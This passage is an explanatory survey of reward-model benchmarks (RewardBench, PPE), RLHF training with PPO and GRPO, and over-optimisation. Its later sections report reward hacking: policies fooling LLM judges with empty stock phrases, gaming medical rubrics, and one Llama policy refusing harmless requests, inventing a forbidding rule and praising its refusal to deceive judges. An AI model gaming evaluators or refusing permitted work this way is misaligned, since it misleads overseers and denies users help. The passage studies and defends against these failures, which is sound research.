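- Chat Hard includes well-written responses that answer a slightly different question.
- Safety rewards refusing dangerous requests, but also answering harmless ones that contain alarming words.
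- Reasoning pairs correct code with code containing a bug, and sound mathematical solutions with faulty ones.

The original score also included test sets from older preference datasets, at half weight.

When *RewardBench* launched, three of its top five models were DPO models, according to Ai2's announcement. By the time of the paper, seven open models trained specifically to score or compare responses had overtaken all of them. The table shows a leading model from each family, with averages across the four main sections.

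| Model | Family | Average | Older test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, 8B | regression | 90.8% | 74.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | prompted judge | 88.1% | – |
| Dong and colleagues' pairwise model, 8B | pairwise | 87.1% | 74.6% |
| Dong and colleagues' scalar model, 8B | Bradley-Terry | 84.7% | 74.9% |
| StableLM 2 Chat, 12B | implicit DPO reward | 81.0% | 48.4% |

The DPO model did worse than random guessing on the older test sets, and other DPO models also scored close to 50%. Some scalar models had an advantage because they had trained on data from the same collections, but the Starling models had not, and the larger one still reached 71.4%. Lambert and colleagues conclude that DPO models generalise poorly to these datasets. However, most of the DPO models were released as chatbots and used different data and base models from the scalar ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect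 of the training method. Lin and colleagues later ran matched experiments and found a smaller gap in the same direction.

RewardBench has since become so easy that it no longer separates the leading models. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) lists scores of 93.6% for the best scalar model in its comparison and 92.7% for the best judge.

### RewardBench 2

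RewardBench 2 appeared in 2025 and at the ICLR conference in 2026. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots. Outside the Ties section, each prompt has one good response and three bad ones, so random guessing scores 25% instead of the 50% it would score with two responses.

Three of the six sections cover mathematics, safety and focus (staying on the question asked). Factuality tests whether a model detects errors that are often hidden deep in a response. Precise instruction following uses constraints that a program can check, such as answering without the letter "u".

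The Ties section has questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Suppose a reward model gives "red" 3.0, "green" 2.6, "violet" 2.1 and the wrong answer "brown" 1.5. It gets part of the credit for scoring every correct answer above the wrong one. It loses the rest because the gap between "violet" and "brown" (0.6) is smaller than the gap between "red" and "violet" (0.9). A policy trained on these scores would have a stronger incentive to replace "violet" with "red" than to replace "brown" with "violet".

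Leading models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. Skywork's first 8-billion-parameter model fell from 92.5% to 73.1%. Part of the drop comes from the format, which requires a model to score the good response above three bad ones instead of one. A model that is right about 92.5% of pairs would do this only 79% of the time if its mistakes were independent. Real mistakes tend to cluster on the same prompts, so the format probably lowers scores by less than this estimate suggests, and harder material accounts for the rest of the drop.

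These are some of the 2025 results, in per cent:

| Model | Family | Average | Factuality | Instructions | Maths | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | Bradley-Terry | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit, 72B | trained judge | 82.1 | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 90.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | prompted judge | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
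| QRM-Gemma-2, 27B | quantile regression | 76.7 | 78.5 | 37.2 | 70.0 | 95.8 | 95.4 | 83.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | prompted judge | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 |

Skywork's 8-billion-parameter scalar model came first, ahead of much larger judges. Its lead over LMUnit is only weak evidence that it is better, because each average has a sampling error of roughly one point. The models differ more on individual sections. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 12 points higher than Skywork's model on mathematics and 18 points lower on focus. The 21 leading models in the paper don't appear to include any implicit DPO rewards or pairwise preference models.

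The benchmark was still in use in September 2026, when *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) listed it as one of five tests. But the judges in the table date from 2025 and developers have since released stronger ones, so these results don't show which family leads in late 2026. Later papers also change the test. The averages in *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) aren't comparable with the ones above because it shows judges four shuffled responses, leaves out the Ties section and sets aside 500 of the remaining prompts for developing its method.

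### What else moves a score

The base model and the training data can matter as much as the type of reward model. Malik and colleagues trained about 120 reward models, all Bradley-Terry. Their best results on one combined dataset were 64.9% with the pre-trained Llama 3.1 8B, 72.8% with its Instruct version and 73.3% with Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. Training the Qwen model on just one of the two datasets in the mixture gave 63.7% or 64.5%, depending on the dataset. These differences of 8 to 10 points among Bradley-Terry models are larger than the gap between first and last place in the table above.

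Larger models also tended to rank higher. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) gives the September 2025 ranks of ten open models on the first RewardBench leaderboard. The three with 27 billion parameters ranked 3rd, 4th and 6th, the five with 8 billion ranked between 11th and 24th, and the one with 2 billion ranked 40th.

An LLM judge's accuracy also varies with its instructions. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the correct response 68% of the time with one standard set of instructions and 59% with another.

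Contamination is another problem, because the first RewardBench took many prompts from public datasets that developers also train on. Overlap doesn't always inflate scores, though, since Skywork's rose slightly after the team removed the overlapping pairs. Developers can also fit a benchmark without training on it, by choosing their data and settings according to its scores, so new prompts help only until developers start selecting models on the new benchmark. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two RewardBench versions correlate less strongly for other developers' models than for their own, which they see as a possible sign of such fitting.

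A benchmark's correct answers can also come from a model related to the one being tested. In RewardBench 2, two language models had to agree on which responses were factual, and GPT-4o applied the safety rubrics. People checked every safety example but only a sample of the factual ones. Where labelling mistakes remain, a judge that tends to make the same mistakes would score higher, and so could a scalar model trained on the labelling models' preferences. The Tulu mixture, one of Malik and colleagues' two training sets, has labels from GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 75.4% on factuality when trained on it and 62.5% when trained on the Skywork data. The Tulu data may teach more about factual errors, or its labels may share some of the test's biases, but these scores don't show which.

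### Changing the style or the wording

Two benchmarks reuse RewardBench's prompts and change the responses. RM-Bench varies style and length, so that a wrong answer can look more thorough than a correct one. reWordBench makes surface changes such as typos and paraphrases, which shouldn't affect the ranking.

A Llama-based reward model from Malik and colleagues scored 88.6% on RewardBench and 71.2% on RM-Bench. The prompts come from the same pool, so the drop must come from the responses, although RM-Bench also uses subtler errors.

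Sensitivity to rewording isn't confined to implicit DPO rewards. Malik and colleagues cite reWordBench for the "surprising brittleness" of reward models in general.

### Whether a better score gives a better policy

Frick and colleagues built Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) to answer this question. One part contains 16,038 votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous chatbots. The other has 2,555 prompts with checkable answers and 32 responses to each, all sampled from the same model, which resembles what a reward model scores during RLHF training.

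They then used each of nine reward models to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO. The original Llama model wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model ranked them. The top-ranked response became the chosen one in each training pair, and a response at a randomly selected rank became the rejected one. The nine trained models and three unmodified Llama models received 12,190 votes over six days on Chatbot Arena in September 2024.

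The table compares the results with two accuracy measures. The human-preference figures are for the harder prompts and come from Frick and colleagues' summary of the project. The RewardBench scores come from developers and later comparisons.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Human preferences | Policy's Arena score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene, 70B | – | 66.6% | 1216 |
| Athene, 8B | – | 64.6% | 1209 |
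| InternLM2, 7B | – | 62.1% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias, 8B | 89.4% | 59.1% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 90.8% | 60.6% | 1189 |
| *Llama before training* | – | – | 1178 |
| Skywork, 8B | 92.5% | 62.4% | 1176 |
| Skywork, 27B | 93.8% | 56.6% | 1173 |
| InternLM2, 20B | 90.2% | 61.0% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4, 340B | 92.0% | 59.3% | 1172 |

Four of the nine policies were no better than the model they started from. The best one led that model by 38 points, which means it would win about 55% of votes in a matchup between the two. Frick and colleagues report a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and policy quality.

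Accuracy on individual human votes predicted the outcome best, with a correlation of 0.77. Using each model's weaker categories instead of its average raised the correlation to 0.80, perhaps because a policy can exploit any area where its reward model is poor. Agreement with the overall ranking of chatbots was almost useless as a predictor. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model matched that ranking closely, with a correlation of 0.95, but predicted only 56.6% of individual votes on hard prompts, compared with 59.8% for a baseline that favours longer responses.

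With only nine policies, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many measures, so the best one will look good partly by chance. All nine reward models were scalar, so the experiment can't show whether judges or DPO rewards train better policies than their accuracy suggests.

### Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning

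Malik and colleagues tested both uses of a reward model. For best-of-n sampling, 113 reward models each picked from 16 responses per question, on questions from seven benchmarks. The models' average RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the responses they picked. The responses came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on example answers. The team chose this fairly weak model because stronger ones gave too many correct responses to show differences between the reward models. The result may therefore overstate how well the benchmark predicts a reward model's performance at picking responses from a strong policy.

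They also used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before PPO. The table shows five of the runs.

| Reward model built from | Training data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, labels reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
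| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

RewardBench 2 identified reward models that would badly damage a policy, but it couldn't rank the good ones by the policies they produced. The nine good reward models that shared the policy's lineage and had trained on similar prompts scored from about 50 to 69 on the benchmark, while the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart a reward model scores different responses, which also affects training.

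The Llama-based reward model did best on the benchmark and in best-of-n sampling, yet hardly improved the policy. Two similar models also did poorly, and changing the KL penalty didn't close the gap. Tulu and Llama Instruct share a pre-trained model and tokenizer, so they differ only in their later training. Reward models trained on prompts unlike those in the PPO run also did worse, though by less. RM-Bench, PPE and the first RewardBench also failed to predict these results. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a top model's training recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

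The PPE results suggest that this advice doesn't apply to every training method. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model was built from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same model as the policy, and brought no improvement, while InternLM2's 7-billion-parameter model came from an unrelated family and raised the policy's score by 26 points. That experiment used DPO on a fixed set of responses. PPO keeps generating new ones, so a mismatch may matter more because the policy can move towards responses that the reward model scores inaccurately. Malik and colleagues used only one starting policy. Testing their Llama-based reward models with a Llama policy would show whether those models were mismatched or just poor at guiding PPO.

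## Using the scores to train a policy

In those PPO runs, the Llama-based reward models ranked responses well but hardly improved the policy. Each update depends on the ranking, but also on how far apart the scores are and whether they stay accurate as the policy learns to raise them.

### From a score to an update

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO turn each score into an advantage, which measures how much better or worse the response scored than expected. As in judge training, the advantage determines how strongly an update reinforces or discourages the response.

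PPO estimates the expected reward with a value model, a second network that learns to predict the reward from the prompt and the text so far. It also stops a response from moving a token's probability any further once that probability has changed by a set proportion, often 20%. GRPO drops the value model and instead subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, then divides by the group's standard deviation, as described earlier for judges.

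GRPO also adds the KL penalty to the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward, as *Part I* (2025) explains. If eight responses score 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6, the average is 4 and the standard deviation is 1.22. The best response gets an advantage of 1.63, the worst gets −1.63, and the two that scored 4 get 0.

Most reward models give meaningful scores only to finished text. In an example from Interconnects' *Why reward models are key for alignment*, "I love to walk the dog" scored 2.3, but adding a comma and the word "what" lowered the score to −0.2. Developers therefore often give little weight to responses that hit the length limit.

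### Offsets, scale and ties

Adding 100 to all eight scores doesn't change the advantages, so it doesn't matter that a Bradley-Terry model's scores have an arbitrary zero point for each prompt. PPO's value model can also correct for this offset, but it has to learn it first.

Multiplying the scores by 10 also leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged, whereas PPO would need a larger β to compensate.

Dividing by the standard deviation hides how far apart the scores were. If four responses score 4.01 and four score 3.99, their advantages are 1 and −1, the same as if they had scored 5 and 3. Noise in the scores then affects the update as strongly as a real difference. The division also gives more weight to prompts on which the responses nearly all succeed or nearly all fail. When one response in eight is right, it gets an advantage of 2.65, but when four are right, each gets 1. Lambert notes that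 some researchers omit the division for this reason, which reduces the weight of hard prompts with only a few correct answers.

As in judge training, a group whose scores all tie, such as eight grades of 4, teaches the policy nothing.

Transformations that change the relative gaps between scores do affect training. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) passes Bradley-Terry scores through the logistic function before GRPO, which puts them between 0 and 1. Scores of 2, 3 and 8 become 0.88, 0.95 and 1.00. The middle response's advantage rises from −0.51 to 0.17, so training encourages a response it would otherwise have discouraged.

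*GOPO* (2026) uses only the ranks of the scores, discarding the gaps between them, and needed less training than GRPO to produce a policy of about the same quality. In a chat experiment with a scalar Skywork reward model, GOPO reached GRPO's final validation reward early, at step 125. GPT-5 preferred the GOPO policy from that step to the final GRPO policy 53% of the time, and 50% of the time in a similar test on summaries.

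### What each family supplies, and its cost

For a group of eight responses, the families compare as follows:

| Family | Reward for a response | Chance that all eight tie | Work to score the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | its score | negligible | 8 passes |
| Implicit DPO reward | its log-ratio times β | negligible | 8 passes through each of two models |
| Pairwise preference model | its average win rate | low | 56 passes for all pairs in both orders |
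| Regression | its predicted grade | negligible | 8 passes |
| LLM judge, grading | its written grade | high on a coarse scale | 8 written verdicts |

A pairwise model that must name a winner always prefers one response to the other, even if they are equally good. Comparing every pair among eight responses takes 28 comparisons, an average of 3.5 wins each, so the responses can't all have the same number of wins. GRPO then trains on these differences, whatever caused them. *EnGRICH* turns tournament results into ranks and uses the ranks as rewards.

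*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a design that takes less compute, in which a judge compares each response to a prompt with the same fixed response, always in the same order. If the order shifts all the responses' scores equally, the shift is another offset that GRPO removes.

Using a judge's expected grade as the reward avoids most ties. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) do this with grades from 0 to 9 in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Rubrics can also produce ties. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) points out that a reward for meeting every criterion is usually zero for the whole group, while a reward for the share of criteria met can't distinguish responses that fail in different ways.

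Using a judge that writes out its reasoning can double the hardware needed for training. Liu and colleagues trained each policy on four machines with eight GPUs each and needed four more machines to run the judge. Comparing all pairs of responses in a group made training about six times slower than grading responses one at a time. Judging can still be cheap in small experiments. *Autorubric* (2026) reports spending about $12 on judging with Gemini 3 Flash for 50 training steps, or about a tenth of a cent per response.

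### An accurate reward model can teach slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies how fast a policy improves. Its key quantity is reward variance, the variance of the scores across responses the current policy is likely to write. Ranking accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the gaps between scores, so a reward model can have perfect accuracy and almost no reward variance.

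Suppose a policy writes responses A, B and C equally often, and their true qualities are 1, 0.5 and 0. One reward model scores them 0.52, 0.50 and 0.48, which is the right order. A less accurate one scores them 1, 0 and 0.5, which wrongly puts C above B. If training can adjust each response's probability separately, the first small step raises average true quality 12.5 times as much with the less accurate model. Both models score A highest, but the less accurate one scores it much further above the other two responses.

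The researchers prove that the time needed to gain a given amount of reward is at least proportional to the reward variance raised to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum tenfold. The proof shows that when the variance is low, the gradient is small and also can't grow quickly. The limit on growth is needed because a gradient that starts small could otherwise grow during training.

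In the example, multiplying the accurate model's scores by 25 would make training with it twice as fast as with the other model. But a single multiplier can't suit every prompt, because a model may separate responses well on one prompt and poorly on another. GRPO's division rescales the scores for each prompt separately, which would correct an even compression but also amplify noise.

The researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, using ArmoRM's score as the true reward. They built five reward models from different mixtures of comparison pairs from UltraFeedback and pairs of the policy's own responses. They also compressed the gaps between true rewards without changing their order. The table shows three of the five mixtures.

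| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half and half | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed model raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned models beat training on the true reward. With longer training, the gains from the learned models levelled off sooner, and the true reward could start to fall.

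Reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one epoch, and accuracy on the policy's responses correlated at −0.28. An average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94. These figures cover only a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers built to train the policy slowly, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy hurts in general.

High variance in the scores isn't enough by itself either. Among four public reward models, the least accurate had the highest variance with every policy. Training on it produced the largest rise in its own score, but not the largest rise in the true reward. Which of the four worked best also depended on the policy, because each policy generates different responses. This may be one reason the Llama-based models failed with a Tulu policy.

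*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) had already found that moderately accurate reward models produced better policies than the most accurate ones, as judged by separate, highly accurate models. Raychev and colleagues saw something similar when they compared two checkpoints of one judge. The judge was 79.2% accurate after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version produced the better policy. These results are not a reason to seek less accurate reward models, since Razin and colleagues show that at almost any level of accuracy, policies improve quickly with some reward models and slowly with others.

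### Over-optimisation

Slow learning wastes computation, but training too long against a flawed score can make the policy worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was the first paper to measure this effect carefully. Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced human raters with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model and tracked the policy's score from the large model, which they treated as the true score.

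The small model's score kept rising, while the true score rose and then fell. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the distance from the starting policy, these curves fitted the true score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Here α and β depend on the reward model, and this β is not the weight of the KL penalty. For best-of-n, the true score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. If α were 1 and β 0.25, the peak would be at a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 responses, and the whole gain would be gone at a divergence of 16. For reinforcement learning, the true score peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000.

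Larger reward models and more comparisons both gave higher true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The true score rose less for a policy with 6 billion parameters than for one with 1.2 billion, but it peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

Random error explains only part of this. If a score is the true quality plus independent noise of equal variance, a response that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better, but true quality still rises with the score. For true quality to fall, the reward model must make larger mistakes on the responses that training moves towards. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) accordingly argues that accuracy matters most among the best responses.

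Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the peak depends on the amount of data. In their model, the largest possible gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence. A developer should therefore let $K$ grow with $\log M$. More data helps very slowly: starting from 1,000 comparisons, doubling $\sqrt{\log M}$ takes $10^{12}$.

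They tested this with up to 300,000 labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the smallest model's peaks, but plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and the square root fit clearly better only for the two larger models. The tests selected or reweighted sampled responses, so they didn't cover training a policy to write new ones.

### How policies exploit each family

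*HARVE* (2026) tested eight scalar reward models on pairs of a good response and one altered to exploit the scorer. The models scored the good response higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs. Some alterations worked far better than others. When the alteration removed expressions of uncertainty, one model scored the good response higher in only 21% of pairs. A 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several smaller ones in most categories. Regression models such as ArmoRM weren't tested, but they also score a response in a single pass, so they may well share these weaknesses.

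DPO also over-optimises, even though it has no separate scorer to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that as a DPO policy moves away from its reference model, its win rate, judged by GPT-4, follows the curve that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning. Smaller models relied more on length, and correcting for length didn't remove the decline in win rates.

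LLM judges can accept answers with no content. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports a training run in which the policy stopped solving problems and wrote only a stock opening phrase. The judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, marked these answers correct even though it had a reference answer to compare them with.

A judge usually has many such flaws, and Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) show in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* how to predict which one a policy will exploit first. For each kind of empty answer, they multiply the number of responses per training step by how often the policy writes that kind of answer and how often the judge accepts it. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that the policy writes 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time earns 3.1 rewards per step. A pattern written 1% of the time and accepted 90% of the time earns only 2.3, so the policy should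 exploit the first pattern sooner, even though the judge rejects it more often.

The prediction was right in all 12 of the main runs in which a policy exploited the judge, while picking the pattern that the judge accepted most often was right in only 6. The patterns were very rare in the policy's natural answers, so the researchers had to plant them in its fine-tuning data. Policies without planted patterns didn't exploit the judge within 300 steps.

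The policy exploited the judge only on hard problems. An empty answer that the judge accepts is often the only success in its group on these problems, so GRPO gives it a very large advantage when dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Higher judge accuracy did not prevent exploitation. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate of two related judges (97.9% against 93.3%) in all three runs and the other in one.

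Rubrics fail in a different way. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on summed scores from medical rubrics. The model's score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria, which test whether the answer gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

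As in the sodium bicarbonate example, easy points such as a reminder to drink fluids can make up for a wrong decision. The paper's remedy is to group related criteria and give credit only if the response meets all of them. If a policy makes the right decision 20% of the time, the reminder earns credit only in those cases. Each group also has a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its credit. These changes raised the physicians' score to 36.8 and the rubric score to 35.0. The untrained model was still well ahead on the physicians' criteria, though it met fewer of the detailed criteria.

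Rubric training also went wrong in early experiments for *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), where policies sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer.

### Policies trained against scalar models and judges

Few experiments change only the type of reward model. *SHE* (2025) did so when training a model that rates how well products match a shopper's search. The pipeline reached a macro F1 score (the average of the F1 scores for each class) of 77.04 without a learned reward model, 77.31 with a scalar one and 77.66 with a generative one. The 0.35-point difference between the scalar and generative reward models is about the size of the sampling error on a test of 13,000 examples.

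For instructions with precise constraints, the evidence favours rubrics more clearly. *OpenRubrics* (2025) reports that a policy trained with its rubric-based judge scored 30.3 on the IFBench test, against 28.2 for a checklist method and 22.4 to 22.8 for a third approach. These are complete training methods that differ in more than the reward. Hu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with their 4-billion-parameter judge, and that policy did significantly better than one trained with a 32-billion-parameter judge.

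Liu and colleagues ran a more controlled study. They used the open model gpt-oss-120b to grade about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9, then trained Qwen3 judges on these grades. Some judges were trained to output a grade immediately, much as a scalar model does, and others to reason first. The researchers used each judge to train policies with GRPO and evaluated the resulting policies with gpt-oss-120b.

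On fixed responses, the trained judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b to a similar degree. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the best-documented direct judge (14 billion parameters) scored 87.8 and a reasoning judge (8 billion) scored 89.3. But every policy trained against a direct judge eventually got near-perfect grades from that judge while its grades from gpt-oss-120b fell. Making the direct judges larger only delayed this, and giving them rubrics didn't stop it. Policies trained against reasoning judges kept improving by gpt-oss-120b's standard.

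But inspection showed that the best-studied of these policies, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, had learned to deceive both judges. It refused harmless requests, invented a rule that forbade them, and added text praising the refusal. It also beat the baseline 89.6% of the time on Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts, where GPT-4.1 was the judge, ranking above Gemini 2.5. A high score from a strong independent judge therefore doesn't prove that a policy is good. A policy trained with a pairwise reasoning judge learned a related trick, making up extra requirements that only its own answer met.

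Raychev and colleagues got the opposite ranking. They trained policies to write stories with online DPO, in which a judge labels pairs of fresh responses. Judges that answered immediately produced policies with a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings, and the average advantage across all eight was 126 points. Increasing the judge's size also helped, even when the judge was already larger than the policy.

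The evaluators may explain the disagreement. Raychev and colleagues evaluated policies with a judge that answers directly, while Liu and colleagues used one that reasons. In each study, the judges that trained the higher-scoring policies resembled the evaluator. Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges avoided the direct judges' failure only when they were trained on gpt-oss-120b's own reasoning. When a different model compared 80 pairs of Raychev and colleagues' stories, the direct judges' policies won only 42. Neither study used human raters, so it remains unclear whether reasoning makes a judge better for training policies.

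The outputs also lost variety despite their high ratings. In one of the story experiments, 94% of the best policy's outputs began with the same line.

### What the defences achieve

The KL penalty is the standard defence against exploitation of the reward model, but its measured benefit is modest. Gao and colleagues found that it works like stopping training early, in that the true score at any distance from the starting policy is no higher with the penalty than without it. In Liu and colleagues' runs, the penalty did not prevent exploitation. In the medical rubric runs, a stronger penalty restored the physicians' score only once the policy had stopped learning.

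A penalty can also be too strong. When Raychev and colleagues lowered its weight from 0.1 to 0.002, the peak rating rose from 357 to 1,122. Their policies hadn't yet reached the point where moving further from the starting model did harm.

Ensembles train several reward models and distrust responses on which they disagree. One version of the idea, from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026), replaces the score $r$ with

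$$r(x,y)-\lambda\,s(x,y),$$

where $s$ measures uncertainty. If three models score one response 2.0, 2.2 and 0.3, the average is 1.5 and the standard deviation 0.85. Another response scores 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5. With λ at 0.5, the first drops to 1.07 and the second to 1.36, so the safer response wins. Ensembles can't help when every member makes the same mistake. Aouad and colleagues cite a study whose title sums up the result: ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

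Fresh labels address the cause because they cover the responses that the policy now writes. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, replacing all the UltraFeedback pairs with pairs of the policy's own responses raised the reward model's accuracy on the policy's responses from 58.7% to 66.0% and doubled the reward variance. Reward models that were accurate only on other models' responses tended to cause over-optimisation. The new pairs came from the starting policy, so the experiment doesn't measure the value of collecting more labels during a run.

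Developers can also train a reward model on attacks. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that policies trained with such reward models stayed closer to the reference model, and that an LLM judge preferred their answers by a statistically significant margin.

Closing one loophole at a time is less reliable. In each of four runs, Lyu and colleagues used a rule to reject one pattern, and the policy exploited a different one. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions for gpt-oss-120b several times to describe the trick they had found, but the model still didn't detect it.

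### Mixed rewards and automatic checks

The Beam developers train with GRPO, using a judge's comparisons as the main reward and subtracting penalties for long answers and long reasoning. The first version of their recipe peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited the judge. The second stopped improving early, and the final one improved throughout training. Their automatic evaluation predicted that the resulting model would beat the rival model GLM 5.2 56.5% of the time, and human raters preferred it 56.3% of the time.

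In mathematics and code, automatic checks often replace the reward model. These checks also make mistakes, but less dangerous ones. When Lyu and colleagues compared their answer checker with a person's marking of 200 solutions, the two disagreed on five, all correct answers that the checker rejected because they were in the wrong format. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* cites evidence that wrongly rewarding a bad answer often does more harm in training than wrongly rejecting a good one.

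Automatic checks can also support a judge when there is no answer key for quality. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) trained a model to write research plans, and the plans grew much longer because a longer plan is likely to meet more criteria. The researchers penalised any final plan that exceeded a strict length limit, but let the model reason at any length beforehand.
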